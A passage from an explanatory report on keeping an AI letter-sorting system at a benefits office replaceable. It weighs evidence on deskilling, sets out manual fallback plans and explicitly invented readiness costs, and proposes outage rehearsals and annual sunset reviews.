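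Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 that the same 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though the true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

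The doctors were also busier in the second period. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from the waiting list, and total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The result held after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain, and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking.

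Another reason for caution is that, on days with AI, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also a lower rate than before the AI arrived. They may have become less careful on all days, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after stopping. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had AI, but afterwards did no better or worse than before once the analysis allowed for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues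 suggest that the loss of skill seen in the Polish study may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

However, the trial cannot rule out a loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors would allow a fall to about 23%. AI also did not help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. A three-year Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in unaided work. But it covered only one centre, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the AI's developers were on the research team. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians lose skill only in the Polish study.

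If the loss of skill in Poland is real, it happened to people who were still doing almost half their colonoscopies without AI. The benefits office therefore cannot assume that regular unaided work will protect its clerks' skills, and has to measure how well they work unaided.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Only two ever practised with all the automatic controls off, yet most could still handle the aircraft well. They had more trouble recognising faulty instruments and navigating without the computer, when they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of 4,686 feet. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study can't prove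 that they had lost these skills. Sorting letters is more like navigating than handling the controls, because it depends on remembering rules and noticing when something is wrong.

Studies have found that using AI can either hinder or help learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which software engineers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish their task significantly faster. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. Across the trials Fan reviews, people generally learned more when they did more of the thinking themselves, for example by asking for explanations instead of answers. But in many of these trials, participants chose how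 to use the AI, so those who used it this way may already have been better learners.

This matters most for clerks who join after the sorter goes live. They only correct its work, so they may never learn to sort letters themselves. Their results with the system will also make them look better prepared than they are. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people scored higher on logic puzzles with AI than they did once it was gone. The office should have new clerks sort by hand for their first few weeks.

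### What the office could do by hand

Suppose the office can call on ten people who know the queues. They are out of practice and take three minutes a letter, so each sorts 160 in an eight-hour day. Together they sort 1,600, or 40% of the day's post. If they take letters in order of arrival, 12,000 are waiting after five days, and a request for emergency money that arrives the next morning waits behind seven and a half days of work.

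They would do better to skim every letter first, for about 30 seconds, looking only for signs of urgency. This takes 33 hours, a day's work for just over four people. In the remaining time they can sort about 930 letters properly, in this order:

1. Letters from people who are in danger or have no money for food (about 40 a day).
2. Letters from prisons and letters with a legal deadline (about 160).
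3. News that affects the next payment, such as new bank details (about 730).

The other 3,070 letters wait. Staff sort fewer letters this way than they would in order of arrival, but most emergencies reach the right team the same day. A tired reader who misses one emergency in twenty would still miss two a day, so a simple program should also search the scanned text for phrases such as "no food".

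The benefit teams have to agree to this reduced service before an outage. The office might promise to sort emergency letters the same day and ordinary ones within ten working days, which it can do only if the outage lasts less than two weeks. After two weeks, about 30,000 letters would be waiting. A working model could sort them overnight for about £300, but the teams would then receive two weeks of post at once. For a longer outage, the office would need either a second model or 25 people just to keep up with new letters.

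### What it costs to stay ready

These are invented yearly costs, at £200 a day for the office's staff and £800 for the contractor.

| Measure | Work each year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided sorting | Half a day a month for ten clerks | £12,000 |
| Training in the rules, with a test | Two days for ten clerks | £4,000 |
| Updating the written procedures | Five staff days | £1,000 |
| Second model kept ready | One contractor day a month, plus test letters | £9,700 |
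| Two rehearsals | 30 staff days and four contractor days | £9,200 |
| **Total** | | **£35,900** |

Over five years this adds about £180,000 to the £1.0 million the office pays for a replaceable design. The table leaves out the disruption to other teams from lending their clerks.

The unaided half-days would also give the office a check on the model and a supply of new acceptance tests, because the clerks would sort about 9,600 real letters a year without seeing the model's answers. Half a day a month is a guess. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which pilots' memory for procedures had declined significantly after four months without flying, so practising once a year is probably too little. The office should track the clerks' speed and accuracy and adjust the hours.

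Training has to cover why a letter goes to a particular queue, as well as which button to press. The accounting firm offered training, and its program could explain its calculations. But the accountants rarely read the explanations, and one recalled not paying attention in training because they assumed the software would handle any change in the law. A short test would have revealed this. The office could give each clerk ten letters and ask for the right queue and the rule behind it.

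Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that organisations have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation, but that losing expertise is a problem when staff remain accountable for the task. The benefits office can let its clerks forget the old filing codes, but they still need to know how to recognise an emergency.

The second model should handle a few live letters every day. O'Reilly's *Creating better disaster recovery plans* explains that the parts of a system that people use only in a disaster need the most testing. The written procedures need the same testing, so a clerk who has never sorted letters should try to follow them, using a copy that stays available when the network is down.

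### Rehearsing the removal

Google has tested its ability to cope with failures since 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an annual multi-day exercise in which engineers deliberately break live systems to check whether the company can keep its services and internal operations running after a disaster. According to an extract on the NNSquad mailing list, Google keeps critical staff, experts and leaders out of the exercise to see whether everyone else can manage without them.

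Network Computing's *Google Vs. Zombies* describes an exercise in which an imaginary earthquake near Google's headquarters took down a data centre. Some engineers had set up their systems to switch to workstations in nearby offices if the data centre failed, but nobody could reach those workstations because the "earthquake" had also disabled the software that checks who is logging in. An inventory of the backups could easily have missed this problem, since each one looked sound by itself.

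The benefits office can do something similar on a smaller scale:

1. **Choose a limited task and time.** For one day, five clerks sort the letters from a fifth of claimants, about 800, which is as many as they should be able to manage.
2. **Set a stopping rule.** The manager on duty restores the system if the clerks miss an emergency letter or fall more than two hours behind.
3. **Switch the system off for those letters.** The contractor blocks the results at the gateway. The model keeps sorting copies in the background, but only a supervisor can see its answers, and uses them to spot any emergency the clerks have missed.
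4. **Keep the experts out.** The contractor's best programmer and the most experienced clerk stay away unless the stopping rule applies.
5. **Measure the results.** The supervisor records how long it takes before the first hand-sorted letter reaches a team, how many letters each clerk sorts, how many go to the wrong queue, and how many are left at the end of the day.
6. **Record every surprise.** If the nightly statistics come out a fifth too low, the supervisor notes who relies on them.
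7. **Repair and repeat.** Each problem gets an owner and a deadline. The office then runs the same test again before trying a longer one, a larger share of the post or a day that the clerks don't know about in advance.

A one-day test will miss anything that happens monthly or yearly. The accounting firm's missing adjustment came to light only months after the change. The office should therefore run one rehearsal across the end of a month and check the yearly reports separately.

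Planned maintenance is an easy opportunity to practise working without a system. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that had to shut down its main information system. Before the shutdown, the hospital gave staff written guides, trained them on an emergency prescribing system and ran mock drills with all the relevant departments. It surveyed users afterwards.

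### Whether rehearsals help

Rehearsals clearly find faults, as Google's did. There is much less evidence that they improve the response to a real outage. Most of the studies come from health care, and they often measure opinions. In *In-Situ Simulation Enhances Emergency Preparedness in Pediatric Care Practices*, all the support staff reported that they had improved after practising emergencies in children's clinics, but people tend to report improvement right after a day of training. A pilot study in Saudi Arabia, *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, concludes that drills can improve decisions and coordination, and suggests holding them about twice a year.

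*No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* is more useful for deciding what to prepare. Actors arrived unannounced at New York health centres, pretending to have an infectious disease. Staff credited written protocols, training and available equipment for what went well. The study did not measure which of these mattered most, but it cites an earlier study in which thorough written procedures predicted better performance in drills.

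Rehearsals can also create false confidence. Kripa Krishnan, who led Google's programme, said after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 that the storm had "corrected a lot of our assumptions" and exposed many gaps, despite years of exercises. The benefits office's one-day test would not show how clerks cope in the second week of an outage, when they are tired and the backlog is growing. The main reasons to rehearse are that it is cheap and that the office would otherwise discover the same faults when claimants are already waiting.

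### An owner and a review date

Someone who runs the service and has the budget and authority to switch the letter-sorter off should be responsible for keeping it replaceable. At the accounting firm, one accountant was responsible for keeping the team's knowledge up to date, but senior managers decided to remove the program without understanding how much it did. The accountant disliked the decision and soon left, taking much of the remaining expertise. The person responsible at the benefits office therefore needs a deputy who takes part in every rehearsal.

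On a fixed date each year, the owner should have to justify keeping the system. The written case should compare the cost of keeping it with the cost of moving away from it, and include results from a recent rehearsal. The review should happen sooner if the supplier announces the system's retirement, the system misses an emergency letter, another team starts using its output, the only person who understands the code leaves, or the office skips a rehearsal.

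Sunset reviews, in which permission to use a system ends on a set date unless somebody renews it, easily become formalities. If the work depends on the system, everyone knows the permission will be renewed, so the owner copies last year's form and changes the date. Years without trouble make this worse. Rinta-Kahila describes how the accounting firm saw no reason to enforce its own training policy while the program was working well.

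A threat to switch off a vital system is not believable, so a failed review should have a smaller consequence that managers would actually impose. For example, they could bar the office from connecting more processes to the letter-sorter until it passes its rehearsal, which would also keep its dependence on the system from growing while it is unprepared. Someone who did not buy the system should judge the review, because the buyer may be reluctant to admit that the purchase was a mistake.

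A few measurements make it harder to renew the system out of habit:

| Measure | Source | When to review early |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a retirement warning to live use of a successor | The last real change of model | More than the notice the supplier promises |
| Hours until hand sorting starts | The last rehearsal | More than two |
| Share of the day's post that ten clerks can sort after skimming all of it | Speeds from the last rehearsal | Below 20% |
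| Emergency letters missed by hand | Known letters mixed into the half-day sessions | Any |
| Clerks who have sorted unaided in the past two months | Staff records | Fewer than eight |
| Unexpected dependencies not yet repaired | The rehearsal log | Any older than three months |

If the office rented its model from Anthropic, it would already need a review under the first measure, because Anthropic promises ten days less notice than the office needs to replace the model. That replacement time has to include security and data protection reviews, or a contractor could report that the model takes one day to replace.
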